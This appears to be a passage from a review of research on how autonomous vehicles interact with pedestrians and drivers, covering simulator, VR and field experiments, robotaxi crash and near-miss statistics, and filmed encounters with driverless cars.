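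The planner and the simulated people may also rely on the same wrong assumptions. If both assume that pedestrians look before they cross, the planner will do well in simulation but badly with someone who crosses while reading a phone. More simulated driving won't expose the error, just as more training didn't help the self-play planner in IDM traffic. A different pedestrian model might expose it, so it makes sense to test with several.

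Another option is to put real people into the simulation. *CommonRoad-Game* (Bi and Wang, 2026) presents a simulator in which a person with a steering wheel and pedals drives among cars controlled by a planner. The planner has to respond to whatever the person does, including cutting in aggressively, and researchers can record the encounter for later tests. In a replay, however, the person cannot respond to a new planner. Even in a live session, the driver sits at a desk and risks nothing in a crash.

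## Experiments with pedestrians and drivers

Real people in front of an AV can hesitate, change their minds or test the car in ways that simulated pedestrians aren't programmed to. But researchers can't expose participants to serious danger, so they slow the vehicle down, show it by projection or in a virtual-reality (VR) headset, or turn the crossing into a game for points. Each of these methods changes how people behave, and not always in the same direction.

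### A real vehicle that plays chicken

Soni and Fox programmed a one-person vehicle to play Sequential Chicken, the game of repeated fast-or-slow choices, and had 27 volunteers each cross in front of it 20 times. For safety, they limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of walking pace. Participants had to place one foot on every floor tile, which slowed them to roughly 0.4 m/s, so a crossing took one or two minutes. A person on board could cut the power by releasing a switch.

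Whenever the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to meet, the vehicle's software chose between full speed and half speed every half second, using the model's randomised strategy with a collision cost of 100 seconds. The recordings contain 572 of these encounters, and pedestrians went first in 57% of them. This is weak evidence that pedestrians were bold, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting distance after each crossing. The vehicle started closer if the pedestrian had gone first and further away if the vehicle had, which pushes the result towards an even split however pedestrians behave.

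Soni and Fox then found that a collision cost of 3 seconds best explained when pedestrians gave way. With that value, the model closely matches how the cumulative chance of yielding rose from about zero at 4 metres to almost one near the meeting point. It fits less well in the last metre, where nearly everyone yielded but the model predicts that only about half would at each turn.

Taken literally, a cost of 3 seconds means people would rather be hit than wait 4 seconds. The test conditions explain much of this. A vehicle moving at 0.2 m/s is unlikely to hurt anyone, and participants knew that the operator on board would stop it. If they expected the operator to prevent nine out of ten collisions, a true cost of 30 seconds would be fitted as 3 seconds. The operator made three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been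 less aggressive without one.

The small steps could bias the figure either way. People who can't move away quickly have a reason to yield sooner, which raises the estimated cost. But the task took 20 to 40 minutes, and people who want to finish have a reason to keep walking. Watching the tiles may also have distracted them from the vehicle. The 3 seconds may partly measure lost personal space instead of fear of a collision.

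The fit also assumes that both players have the same collision cost and play the best strategy for it, but the vehicle used a cost of 100 seconds. In the single-turn version of the game, a car with that cost goes only 1% of the time. Against that car, a pedestrian with a cost of 3 seconds would lose 0.03 seconds on average by going and 1.01 seconds by yielding, so the pedestrian should always go. But the participants slowed down immediately in 26% of contested moments. Either they disliked the encounter more than the fitted cost suggests, or they hadn't worked out how rarely the vehicle would go.

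The experiment shows that people near a slow robot give way more as it gets closer, roughly as the model describes. Soni and Fox acknowledge that another model might fit better. An engineer could not use the 3-second figure for a car travelling at 8 m/s.

### Saving time with thinner margins

Varga and colleagues tested their interaction-aware planner on 25 people. The planner uses the car's arrival time to predict how likely a pedestrian is to cross. A projector showed a street on the wall of a dark room, and the view changed as participants walked. They used a joystick to show how strongly they intended to cross.

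The experiment compared the interaction-aware planner with two others. A cautious planner ignored the joystick, stopped for anyone near the road when the time to collision was short, and moved off carefully after a set wait. A rule-based planner applied simple thresholds, such as yielding if the joystick was more than halfway. The interaction-aware planner optimised the car's speed given the pedestrian's predicted response. It also gave less weight to a stated intention as time passed, so that a pedestrian who signalled but stood still couldn't block the car forever.

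The measurements come from two awkward situations in which participants approached the road, hesitated at the edge, and then either crossed or let the car go.

| | Cautious | Rule-based | Interaction-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until resolved, person crosses | 28.5 s | 18.9 s | 27.5 s |
| Time until resolved, car goes | 29.7 s | 16.1 s | 17.2 s |
| Average TTC, person crosses | 42.1 s | 7.7 s | 7.9 s |
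| Average TTC, car goes | 41.3 s | 7.9 s | 7.6 s |
| Braking needed, person crosses | 2.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| Braking needed, car goes | 1.9 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| Average rating, out of 15 | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| Participants' first choice | 5 | 14 | 5 |

When participants let the car go, the interaction-aware planner resolved the encounter 12.5 seconds (42%) sooner than the cautious one. Average time to collision fell by 82%, and the braking needed to avoid a collision rose by 46%. When participants crossed, the planner saved only 1 second on average, although time to collision fell by about the same percentage. In a few of those runs, the person hesitated partway across and the car kept adjusting its speed, which made the encounter very long.

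The drop in TTC exaggerates the loss of safety. To calculate TTC, Varga and colleagues add the car's and the pedestrian's distances to the meeting point and divide the sum by the car's speed, using 0.05 m/s whenever the actual speed is lower. If the distances add up to 5 metres, a stationary car therefore has a TTC of 100 seconds. The cautious car stood still for much of the encounter, so its average was bound to be high. The braking measure has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it is close to zero while the car is stopped. Neither average shows the smallest gap between the car and the pedestrian, which matters most for safety.

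The cautious planner was also slow partly because of how long Varga and colleagues set it to wait, and a shorter wait would have reduced the other planners' advantage. The joystick helped those planners too, because participants used it to communicate directly what a real car has to infer from posture and movement.

Most participants preferred a planner that took their intentions into account, usually the simpler, rule-based one. The difference in ratings between it and the interaction-aware planner could be due to chance, and several people said they couldn't tell the two apart. Varga and colleagues suggest that a single pedestrian at a single crossing is too easy a case to reveal the more complex planner's strengths. This is plausible, but they didn't test a harder case. Some participants liked the cautious car, and one said it felt safest and always gave them the chance to cross.

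### Giving an AI the norms that people follow

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much faster contest on a screen, which typically lasted six seconds. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their straight paths crossed, and the players could only speed up or slow down. Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent changing speed. The first to get through gained 50. After a collision, the pedestrian's player finished on −150 points and the vehicle's player on −100.

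In the first stage, 96 adults played 3,456 of these games with one another. Yang and colleagues compared games that went well with games that went badly and identified three norms.

| Norm | What it asks of the players | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictability | Make it clear early who will go first | Uncertainty about the outcome |
| Value alignment | One presses on while the other gives way | Sum of the two SVO angles, ideally near 90° |
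| Advantage awareness | Whoever has the advantage goes first | Starting positions, speeds and collision penalties |

Uncertainty here is the entropy of three possible outcomes: the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or they collide. It is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely, and 0.57 bits when one has a 90% chance and the others 5% each. For value alignment, SVO angles of 20° and 70° would match well. Yang and colleagues infer the angle from how far and how fast each player has moved, so anyone in a hurry counts as selfish.

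They then added the norms to the instructions for five language models. The models were too slow to play live. Instead, they chose speeds at 6,924 moments from the recorded games while the other player repeated their original moves for two seconds. A separate neural network estimated the chance of a collision. Given only the rules, four of the five models had a higher estimated collision risk than people did. The fifth was safer but less likely to go first. With the norms, three of the models had a lower estimated collision risk than people and were just as likely to go first.

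For the live test, Yang and colleagues trained small, fast networks to copy one of the models under four sets of instructions. Another 24 people played 72 games each against them, without being told that all their opponents were AI. The two players' combined score was 43% higher with the norm-guided network than in games between people. From the individual scores in the first stage, people averaged about 42 points each against one another, or 83 per pair. The reported percentages then imply these combined scores:

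| Who played the human participant | Approximate combined score |
|---|---|
| AI with only the rules | 30 |
| AI told to infer the other player's intention first | 79 |
| Another person | 83 |
| AI told to avoid risk | 106 |
| AI with the three norms | 119 |

The human partners gained even more than the AI. They averaged 68 points with the norm-guided network, which scored about 51. The network probably let them go first more often or lost more points by changing speed.

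However, a plain instruction to avoid risk achieved most of the improvement over the basic version. The scores also combine safety and efficiency. Colliding makes a pair lose 250 points instead of sharing 120, so ten fewer collisions per hundred games would add 37 points to the average. That could account for the whole advantage over human pairs. The estimates from recorded games suggest that the norms reduce collision risk, but the live scores don't separate this effect from time saved.

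The advantage norm would be troubling on a real street. Under this norm, the vehicle should be more assertive because it has less to lose in a collision, which amounts to giving way to whoever can do more harm. At a crosswalk, this can conflict with the pedestrian's right of way, which the game does not include. Participants in the experiment also risked little, since the penalty for a collision was worth only 6 to 9 seconds of speeding up or slowing down.

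### Braking early enough to be understood

Pedestrians mostly judge a car by its movement, so they can infer from its braking that it will yield. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso et al., 2023) tested this at a real crosswalk on a Spanish university campus with 32 participants, who took turns as pedestrian and passenger. A self-driving car approached at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 or 20 metres before its stopping point.

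The pedestrian stood facing away from the road and turned round on a signal from the researchers. A backup driver sat behind a lowered sun visor. The car always stopped in the test runs, but participants didn't know that it would, and they had first watched it drive past without stopping. These are the results for runs with no lights or screens to explain what the car was doing:

| | Braking from 40 m | Braking from 20 m |
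|---|---|---|
| Deceleration | 0.86 m/s² | 1.73 m/s² |
| Pedestrians' confidence that the car would stop, out of 7 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Passengers' confidence in the car, out of 7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Pedestrians who found the braking aggressive | 0 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Passengers who found the braking aggressive | 0 of 32 | 24 of 32 |
| Pedestrians who found the braking too cautious | 18 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
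| Passengers who found the braking too cautious | 12 of 32 | 1 of 32 |

Early braking made both groups more confident, and pedestrians stepped into the lane while the car was further away, which fits the simulator results of Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues. Starting to brake at 40 metres instead of 20 gives the pedestrian 2.4 seconds' more notice and delays the car's arrival at the stopping point by only those 2.4 seconds. If the pedestrian crosses sooner as a result, the car may not have to stop.

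Three quarters of passengers found the later braking aggressive, compared with about a third of pedestrians, even though it was gentler than many everyday stops. Most pedestrians rated early braking as too cautious, but it gave them more confidence and got them across sooner. A company that asked people only whether its cars were too cautious might make them brake later, and so leave both passengers and pedestrians less confident.

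A car's position in its lane is a more ambiguous signal. Moving towards the kerb could mean that the car is pulling in to stop, or that it won't leave the pedestrian any room.

### Warnings on a fixed track

Del Re and colleagues used a small robot to study a vehicle that can't steer around people. The robot followed a fixed route, like a tram, through a pedestrian area in Linz, Austria. Ten participants walked back and forth across the route while answering trivia questions on a phone, sometimes with music playing through headphones. When someone entered the strip in front of the robot, they received a warning from the robot, the phone, both or neither.

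The researchers analysed 184 encounters. They calculated post-encroachment time (PET) for people who crossed in front, and used the lowest time to collision (TTC) during the approach for people who stopped. They excluded from the main comparison the condition in which participants wearing headphones received a warning only from the robot, because people had trouble hearing the warning.

| | No warning | Warning |
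|---|---|---|
| Crossed in front | 84 | 67 |
| Stopped for the robot | 3 (3%) | 15 (18%) |
| Average PET of those who crossed | 2.97 s | 3.41 s |

The overall difference in PET could be due to chance (p = 0.10), but the difference was statistically significant among participants wearing headphones. Participants without headphones could hear the noisy robot coming, so a warning gave them less new information. Only three people stopped without a warning, too few for a statistical test of TTC.

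The rise in PET could have occurred without anyone crossing with more time to spare, because people who stop have no PET. If a warning persuades those who would have crossed with the least time to spare to stop instead, the average among those who still cross goes up. The increase in stopping is therefore at least as important as the change in PET, and reporting PET alone would hide it.

### Drivers around automated trucks

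Experiments with drivers usually take place in driving simulators. *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che et al., 2026) describes three that involved platoons of automated trucks that follow one another closely to save fuel. In an experiment with 42 drivers, those who met a recognisable platoon merged with a time to collision about 20% longer and kept a steadier speed.

In another experiment, 40 drivers encountered a platoon of three trucks near highway exits. More drivers merged when the gaps between the trucks were larger, and more changed lanes late when the gaps were smaller. In the remaining experiment, with 38 drivers, smaller gaps made overtaking more likely to succeed, presumably because the platoon was shorter. A planner that keeps the gaps small can therefore help drivers who want to pass the trucks but hinder those who need to get through them to an exit.

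### Why virtual streets give different answers

Ye and colleagues list one comparison in which the critical gap, the shortest gap in traffic that a pedestrian will accept, was 5.1 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in VR. This difference could make a planner based on the VR figure dangerous. A car 50 metres away at 30 km/h will arrive in 6 seconds. The planner would predict that the pedestrian will wait, but many real pedestrians would step out.

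But the same comparison found almost no difference in the gaps people took. *Demonstration of virtual reality simulation as a tool* (2023) reports a median accepted gap of 8.05 seconds on the street and 8.20 seconds in VR, which is not a statistically significant difference. Both results can be true if traffic is light. When most gaps last 8 seconds or more, a person who needs 5 seconds and a person who needs 7 will take the same ones. They behave differently only when a gap lasts about 6 seconds, which is also when a planner most needs to predict what they will do.

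Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) also found that participants were more cautious in VR. For *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, they built a virtual copy of a real crosswalk and tested 18 people with an AV in both settings. One possible reason for the extra caution is that cars seem faster in VR, as they did in a validation study that *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) describes.

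People may also walk slightly faster in VR. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) measured an average crossing speed of 1.68 m/s, compared with 1.58 m/s in published street data. The 2023 comparison also found a difference of about 6%, though it could have been due to chance. Faster walkers need less time to cross, so a longer accepted gap in VR leaves even more spare time than the difference in gap length indicates.

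The way participants respond can shift results in the opposite direction. In *Investigating pedestrian crossing decision with autonomous cars in virtual reality* (2023), people either walked across a virtual street or only signalled that they would cross. Those who signalled had a lower critical gap and felt less stress. This may have affected Ye and colleagues' own survey, in which 603 people watched VR videos of automated truck platoons and accepted an average gap of 5.35 seconds. That gap is short for a line of trucks, and people who had to walk in front of them would probably have waited for a longer one.

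People also act more boldly in experiments that remove the danger. Soni and Fox's experiment with a slow vehicle implied a collision cost of 3 seconds, and the points in the screen game set a similar one. Soni and Fox say that earlier tests of Sequential Chicken, including some in VR where collisions could occur, also produced lower costs than they would expect in real life. VR therefore doesn't always make people more cautious, because a task that rewards getting through quickly can outweigh the effect of the headset.

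A planner that learned from overcautious participants would drive on in front of people who were about to cross, while one that learned from participants who risked nothing would predict that everyone would push in, and would brake for pedestrians who were going to wait. Combining the two kinds of data wouldn't reliably cancel these errors, because they depend on the speed, the task and the available gaps. Researchers would do better to check the critical gap on a real street at the speeds the AV will drive.

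Most of these experiments also involve one pedestrian at a time. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *A Virtual Reality Study on the Interaction Between Multiple Pedestrians*, had two people cross in the same virtual space and found that each person's presence changed how the other moved. In the Spanish crosswalk study, 24 of the 32 participants became more confident about meeting an AV as a pedestrian after a series of runs in which the car always stopped for them. A half-hour test can show people starting to learn from experience, but not how a neighbourhood will treat the cars after a year.

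### When comfort and margins disagree

Comfort ratings only sometimes match what people do. Izquierdo and colleagues found that early braking raised pedestrians' confidence and led them to cross sooner. When the car braked late, a green light on its bumper still raised their confidence but didn't lead them to cross sooner. With questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that the light worked equally well whether the car braked early or late.

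In Varga and colleagues' experiment, participants gave higher ratings to the planners with lower average safety margins. These ratings don't show that people enjoy close calls, because the final questions asked which planner was most appropriate and whether participants could imagine it in real traffic. A car that stands still for half a minute may seem inappropriate even if it feels safe, so a separate question about safety might have produced a different ranking.

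A feeling of danger doesn't guarantee a larger margin either. *Enhancing Safety in Automated Ports* (Che, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had 33 people cross in front of automated vehicles in a virtual port. When containers or other objects partly blocked the view, participants felt more at risk, waited longer and chose larger gaps. Even so, their PET was shorter than with a clear view, meaning they left the vehicle's path with less time to spare. Time pressure made it harder for them to compensate. An AV approaching a blocked view therefore needs to slow down even for people who are already being careful, because their caution doesn't mean they have left enough room.

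## Crash and near-miss rates on public roads

Experiments can measure how close people come to an AV, but not how often someone gets hurt. Robotaxis have now driven enough miles on public roads for crash rates to be calculated, although these rates reflect everything about how the cars drive, including how they behave around other people.

### How the insurers counted crashes

In July, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, released *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four metropolitan areas from 2021 to 2024. AV companies had to report almost any contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, while people don't report about half of their crashes to the police.

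Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records from all companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and events that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. They also excluded two with unusable descriptions, which left 736. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the cost of the AV's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

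Those Waymo cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Both rates exclude freeways.

The comparison depends heavily on the filter. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human one, while counting only the "yes" cases would put it 88% below. To check their judgements, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement in the reports and found them in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, which suggests that the judgements were reasonable.

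| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, and with one fewer it would have been 48% below the human rate. The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage because the human rate covers the whole urban region, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city, where crashes are probably more frequent.

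The result applies only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger comparison covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It shows 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

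| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All injury crashes | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The expected numbers come from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo adjusts them for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown, so they average 3. If an AV drives three quarters of its miles downtown, its fair benchmark is 5.

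Waymo also adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The two studies report very different injury crash rates but almost the same reduction relative to human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81%. Waymo's own figures are 0.67 and 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues excluded cases that they thought nobody would have reported. Because the methods differ so much, the agreement between the two results is better evidence than either result alone.

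The insurers' sample provides less support for the pedestrian and cyclist figures because it had only one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate. The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer pedestrians and cyclists therefore comes almost entirely from Waymo's own comparison, although other researchers can check its crash counts against the federal reports.

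Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. At the human rate in the insurers' data, drivers would be involved in about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so we can infer little from the absence of any.

### What the totals combine

A Waymo car doesn't depend on a driver who might be drunk, texting or asleep. It has sensors on all sides, and Waymo designs it to keep to the speed limit. The human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so an AV that always monitored its surroundings might have a lower crash rate even if it never showed courtesy to other road users. The 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes could come from slowing early for people at the kerb, from detecting them sooner in the dark, or from both.

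Newer safety equipment and empty cars do not fully explain Waymo's lower rates of crashes and injuries. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims than human-driven cars in general and 86% fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment. Empty robotaxis leave fewer people to injure, and 31 of the 64 cars in the insurers' sample had nobody inside. However, crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82% in Waymo's data, and a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in it.

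To measure the effect of courtesy, a company could run two versions of its planner on the same streets, with the same sensors and speed limits, and change only how readily the car gives way. Neither the insurers' study nor Waymo's data includes such a comparison.

### Before and after the more assertive driving

The closest substitute is to compare Waymo's crash record before and after it made its cars more assertive in 2025. The insurers' data end in December 2024, so they cover only the earlier period. Waymo's later figures include the period since the change, but they are running totals that pool all its software versions, so the newer miles have to be separated out.

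An older example still on Waymo's site lists 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a distance the fleet probably reached in the spring of 2025. By June 2026 the total was about 80.

| | Driverless miles | Crashes with an airbag deployment | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the older count | 71.1 million | 34 | 0.48 |
| From then to June 2026 | 200.2 million | about 46 | 0.23 |

The rate fell by about half, which is too large a drop to attribute to chance. The available injury totals start later. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalistic review of crash reports, puts Waymo's injury reduction at 82% as of the end of 2025, after about 170 million miles. The reduction was still 82% after another 101 million miles, so the newer miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones, relative to human drivers. But the 2025 total already includes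 months of more assertive driving, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison.

These figures give no sign that assertive driving made the cars more dangerous overall. But Waymo also expanded its service and updated other parts of its software, and those changes could have hidden a small increase in risk. Waymo may also have revised its older crash counts.

This evidence is weakest for pedestrians. Hitting a pedestrian rarely sets off an airbag, and seven injury crashes in 271 million miles are too few to compare across two periods. A 50% increase in the risk to pedestrians probably wouldn't be detectable in these data.

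### Robotaxis hit from behind

Rear-end collisions make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected 17% for human drivers. The share is high mainly because Waymo has so few crashes of other kinds. Its rate of rear-end injury crashes is still 48% lower than the human rate.

That figure combines hitting another vehicle with being hit. Teoh and colleagues separated the two for two-vehicle crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers, and other drivers ran into them 40% less often. The second estimate is based on 13 crashes, and its confidence interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

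Waymo's larger dataset suggests a smaller advantage. Each rear-end crash has one driver who hits and one who is hit, so human drivers would be hit in about 85 of the 169 crashes expected of them. If Waymo's car was in front in nearly all of its 88 crashes, then its cars are hit from behind about as often as human-driven ones, at least in crashes that injure someone. This estimate is rough because Waymo's summary doesn't give the number of crashes in which its car was in front, but it suggests that the improvement comes mostly from Waymo's cars not running into others.

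Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and an injury or airbag deployment. Most had little to do with courtesy, since in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Stopped at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
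| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Six yielding crashes in roughly 100 million miles would be about 16 over the full 271 million miles. Even if yielding caused all 16, that is far fewer than the 87 pedestrian injury crashes Waymo estimates its cars avoided. Nobody knows how many of those 87 were avoided by yielding, but the comparison makes it unlikely that stopping for pedestrians does more harm than good.

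Abrupt or unexpected stops may still contribute to rear-end crashes. In one crash report to NHTSA, a Waymo moved off when the light turned green, then stopped for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, and the car that had been waiting behind ran into it. In another, a Waymo turning right waited for one pedestrian, moved forward, and stopped again for a second who was approaching the kerb, and an SUV hit it from behind. In both cases the Waymo started and then stopped again, which could mislead a driver behind even if the braking was gentle. Understanding AI also found two cases of possible phantom braking, in which a car stops for something that isn't there.

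Written crash reports rarely include how hard the AV braked or how closely the other driver was following, so they don't establish whether the AV's braking contributed to the crash. To find out, researchers would need to compare the stops that ended in a crash with the many that didn't.

Waymo and two drivers disagreed about why one of its cars had stopped before a crash in Denver on 27 August 2026. According to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, the empty Waymo had stopped at an intersection with no marked crosswalk or stop sign. A driver hit the car stopped behind it and pushed that car into the Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason. Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian who was waiting to cross and then did. One driver said they hadn't seen anyone crossing.

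Police cited the driver at the back for following too closely and found no sign that the Waymo had caused the crash. The driver directly behind the Waymo stopped in time, which suggests that the Waymo's braking wasn't too abrupt for a following driver to react. But a legal finding of fault doesn't settle whether the stop contributed to the crash. An AV that stops for more people gives the drivers behind it more chances to make a mistake, even if every stop is lawful.

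If the middle car had stopped a little further back, the Waymo might not have been hit, and Waymo's comparison would have left out the crash. The company counts only crashes in which something hits its vehicle, to match police data on human drivers. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out collisions between other people reacting to an AV. Understanding AI describes one from October 2025, in which a Waymo stopped on a freeway and two vehicles collided as one went around it.

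### Near misses with pedestrians

Near misses could reveal the effect of a new planner sooner than crashes. Ideally, researchers would record AVs and human-driven cars at the same crossings. *Steering the Future* (Alozi, 2023), a dissertation that includes papers written with Mohamed Hussein, has data on both, but from different places. The AV data come from 129 kilometres of driving by two fleets, which operated autonomously most of the time. The data on human-driven cars come from video of six intersections with traffic lights in Bellevue, Washington. Every conflict had a post-encroachment time (PET) or time to collision (TTC) below 5 seconds.

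| | AVs, Boston and Singapore | AVs, Palo Alto | Human-driven cars, Bellevue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with a PET | 158 | 25 | 6,072 |
| Average PET | 2.56 s | 2.49 s | 2.43 s |
| Conflicts with a TTC | 512 | 60 | – |
| Average TTC | 1.81 s | 1.97 s | – |

The AVs seem to leave pedestrians slightly more time, but Alozi says the two datasets aren't meant for comparison. The AVs recorded conflicts on many kinds of streets, while the fixed cameras covered only the Bellevue intersections. The averages also leave out every encounter above 5 seconds. A car that gives pedestrians 6 seconds at nine crossings and 2 seconds at the tenth would therefore have an average PET of 2 seconds. A useful comparison also needs the number of near misses per encounter.

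Alozi also cites 70 hours of video of automated shuttles in Québec. The shuttles interacted safely with pedestrians, but the gaps between them and human-driven vehicles were shorter than usual.

### From near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates how often very rare events happen, such as a flood higher than any on record. In traffic, researchers treat a collision as a near miss with a post-encroachment time (PET) of zero. They fit a curve to the closest near misses and extend it to zero to estimate how often collisions happen.

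At one Bellevue intersection, Alozi counted 889 conflicts and set a threshold u of 1.55 seconds, which 118 of them fell below. The chance that a conflict below the threshold goes all the way to a collision is

P = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how far below the threshold conflicts tend to fall, and ξ how quickly the most extreme ones become rare. The fitted values were 0.547 and −0.203, which gives

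P = (1 − 0.203 × 1.55 / 0.547)^(1/0.203) = 0.015

Multiplying by 118/889, the share of conflicts below the threshold, gives 0.002, or one collision in about 500 conflicts.

Alozi scales this up to 1.1 collisions in five years, compared with two on record, but the uncertainty range is 0 to 48.5. The scaling also appears to leave out the number of conflicts. If one in 500 conflicts were a collision, the 889 conflicts seen in a few days of video would have included almost two collisions, and there would be roughly 1,000 in five years. The close match with the crash record therefore only weakly supports the method.

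For the AVs, the same approach predicts 2.3 to 3.7 collisions with pedestrians per million kilometres, after allowing for speed and turning movements. In a larger study, *Active Road User Interactions With Autonomous Vehicles*, Alozi and Hussein used over 1,500 hours of driving from five sources to predict 2.17 collisions per million kilometres with pedestrians and cyclists together.

Waymo's vehicles had 16 injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, or 0.04 per million kilometres, compared with a benchmark of 0.36 for human drivers. The predicted rate is about 60 times Waymo's and six times the human benchmark. Some of the gap may arise because the AVs in the study were older and came from several developers, and because some collisions cause no injury. But a prediction so far above even the human rate suggests that the method overestimates how often near misses turn into crashes.

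Alozi and Hussein's study is more useful for identifying which situations are risky. Right turns by AVs were the riskiest movement for pedestrians, and left turns were the riskiest for cyclists. The study also found that some AVs turned right aggressively in front of pedestrians or misread their intentions, and that pedestrians tended to break the rules more around AVs.

Other researchers avoid choosing a threshold by dividing the data into short blocks and keeping only the closest near miss in each. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (Anis, Zhou and Lord, 2025) applies this method to near misses between vehicles, and between vehicles and kerbs, on a Miami boulevard. *A corridor-level pedestrian crash risk assessment framework using autonomous vehicle sensor data* (Singh) applies it to pedestrians on a Miami road and reports estimates reasonably close to the historical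 number of crashes. *A Bayesian extreme value theory modelling framework to assess corridor-wide pedestrian safety* (Singh, Ali and Haque, 2024) describes the same approach. These studies are better support for extreme value theory, but they used AVs mainly to record traffic, so they provide little evidence on whether AVs cause fewer near misses than human drivers.

Robotaxi companies could answer that question with their own recordings. Waymo's public downloads cover mileage, crashes and human benchmarks, but not near misses, hard braking or the delay its cars cause. Understanding AI describes the other US operators as generally less transparent, and notes that Tesla removes the description of what happened from its federal crash reports. The hard-braking reports that California now requires could help show whether AVs stop too abruptly for the drivers behind them.

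## Filmed and reported encounters with robotaxis

Much of what outsiders know about robotaxis' near misses, sudden stops and delays comes from sources such as passengers' videos, journalists' tests and school bus cameras that record passing vehicles. This evidence can show how an encounter went wrong and what people thought the car was doing. It can't show how often such problems occur, because hardly anyone films or reports an ordinary trip.

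### Why a halted car is hard to read

For *The Halting Problem* (2023), Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen gathered 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023), which says enthusiasts filmed the videos from the back seat while testing self-driving cars. The researchers analysed particular sequences in depth instead of counting events across the collection.

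In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. The car stops next to them anyway and stays there for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car starts moving too, and they jump back onto the pavement. The passenger in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology.

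The family had time to walk about 15 metres in those eleven seconds, so they could have crossed if they had trusted the car to stay stopped. Had its software recognised the wave, the car could have left at once. A stationary car looks the same whether it is yielding, waiting for something else or stuck. In the pedestrian model by Tian and colleagues, the chance of crossing reaches 100% once the car is stationary, which is realistic only if the car has stopped to let pedestrians cross.

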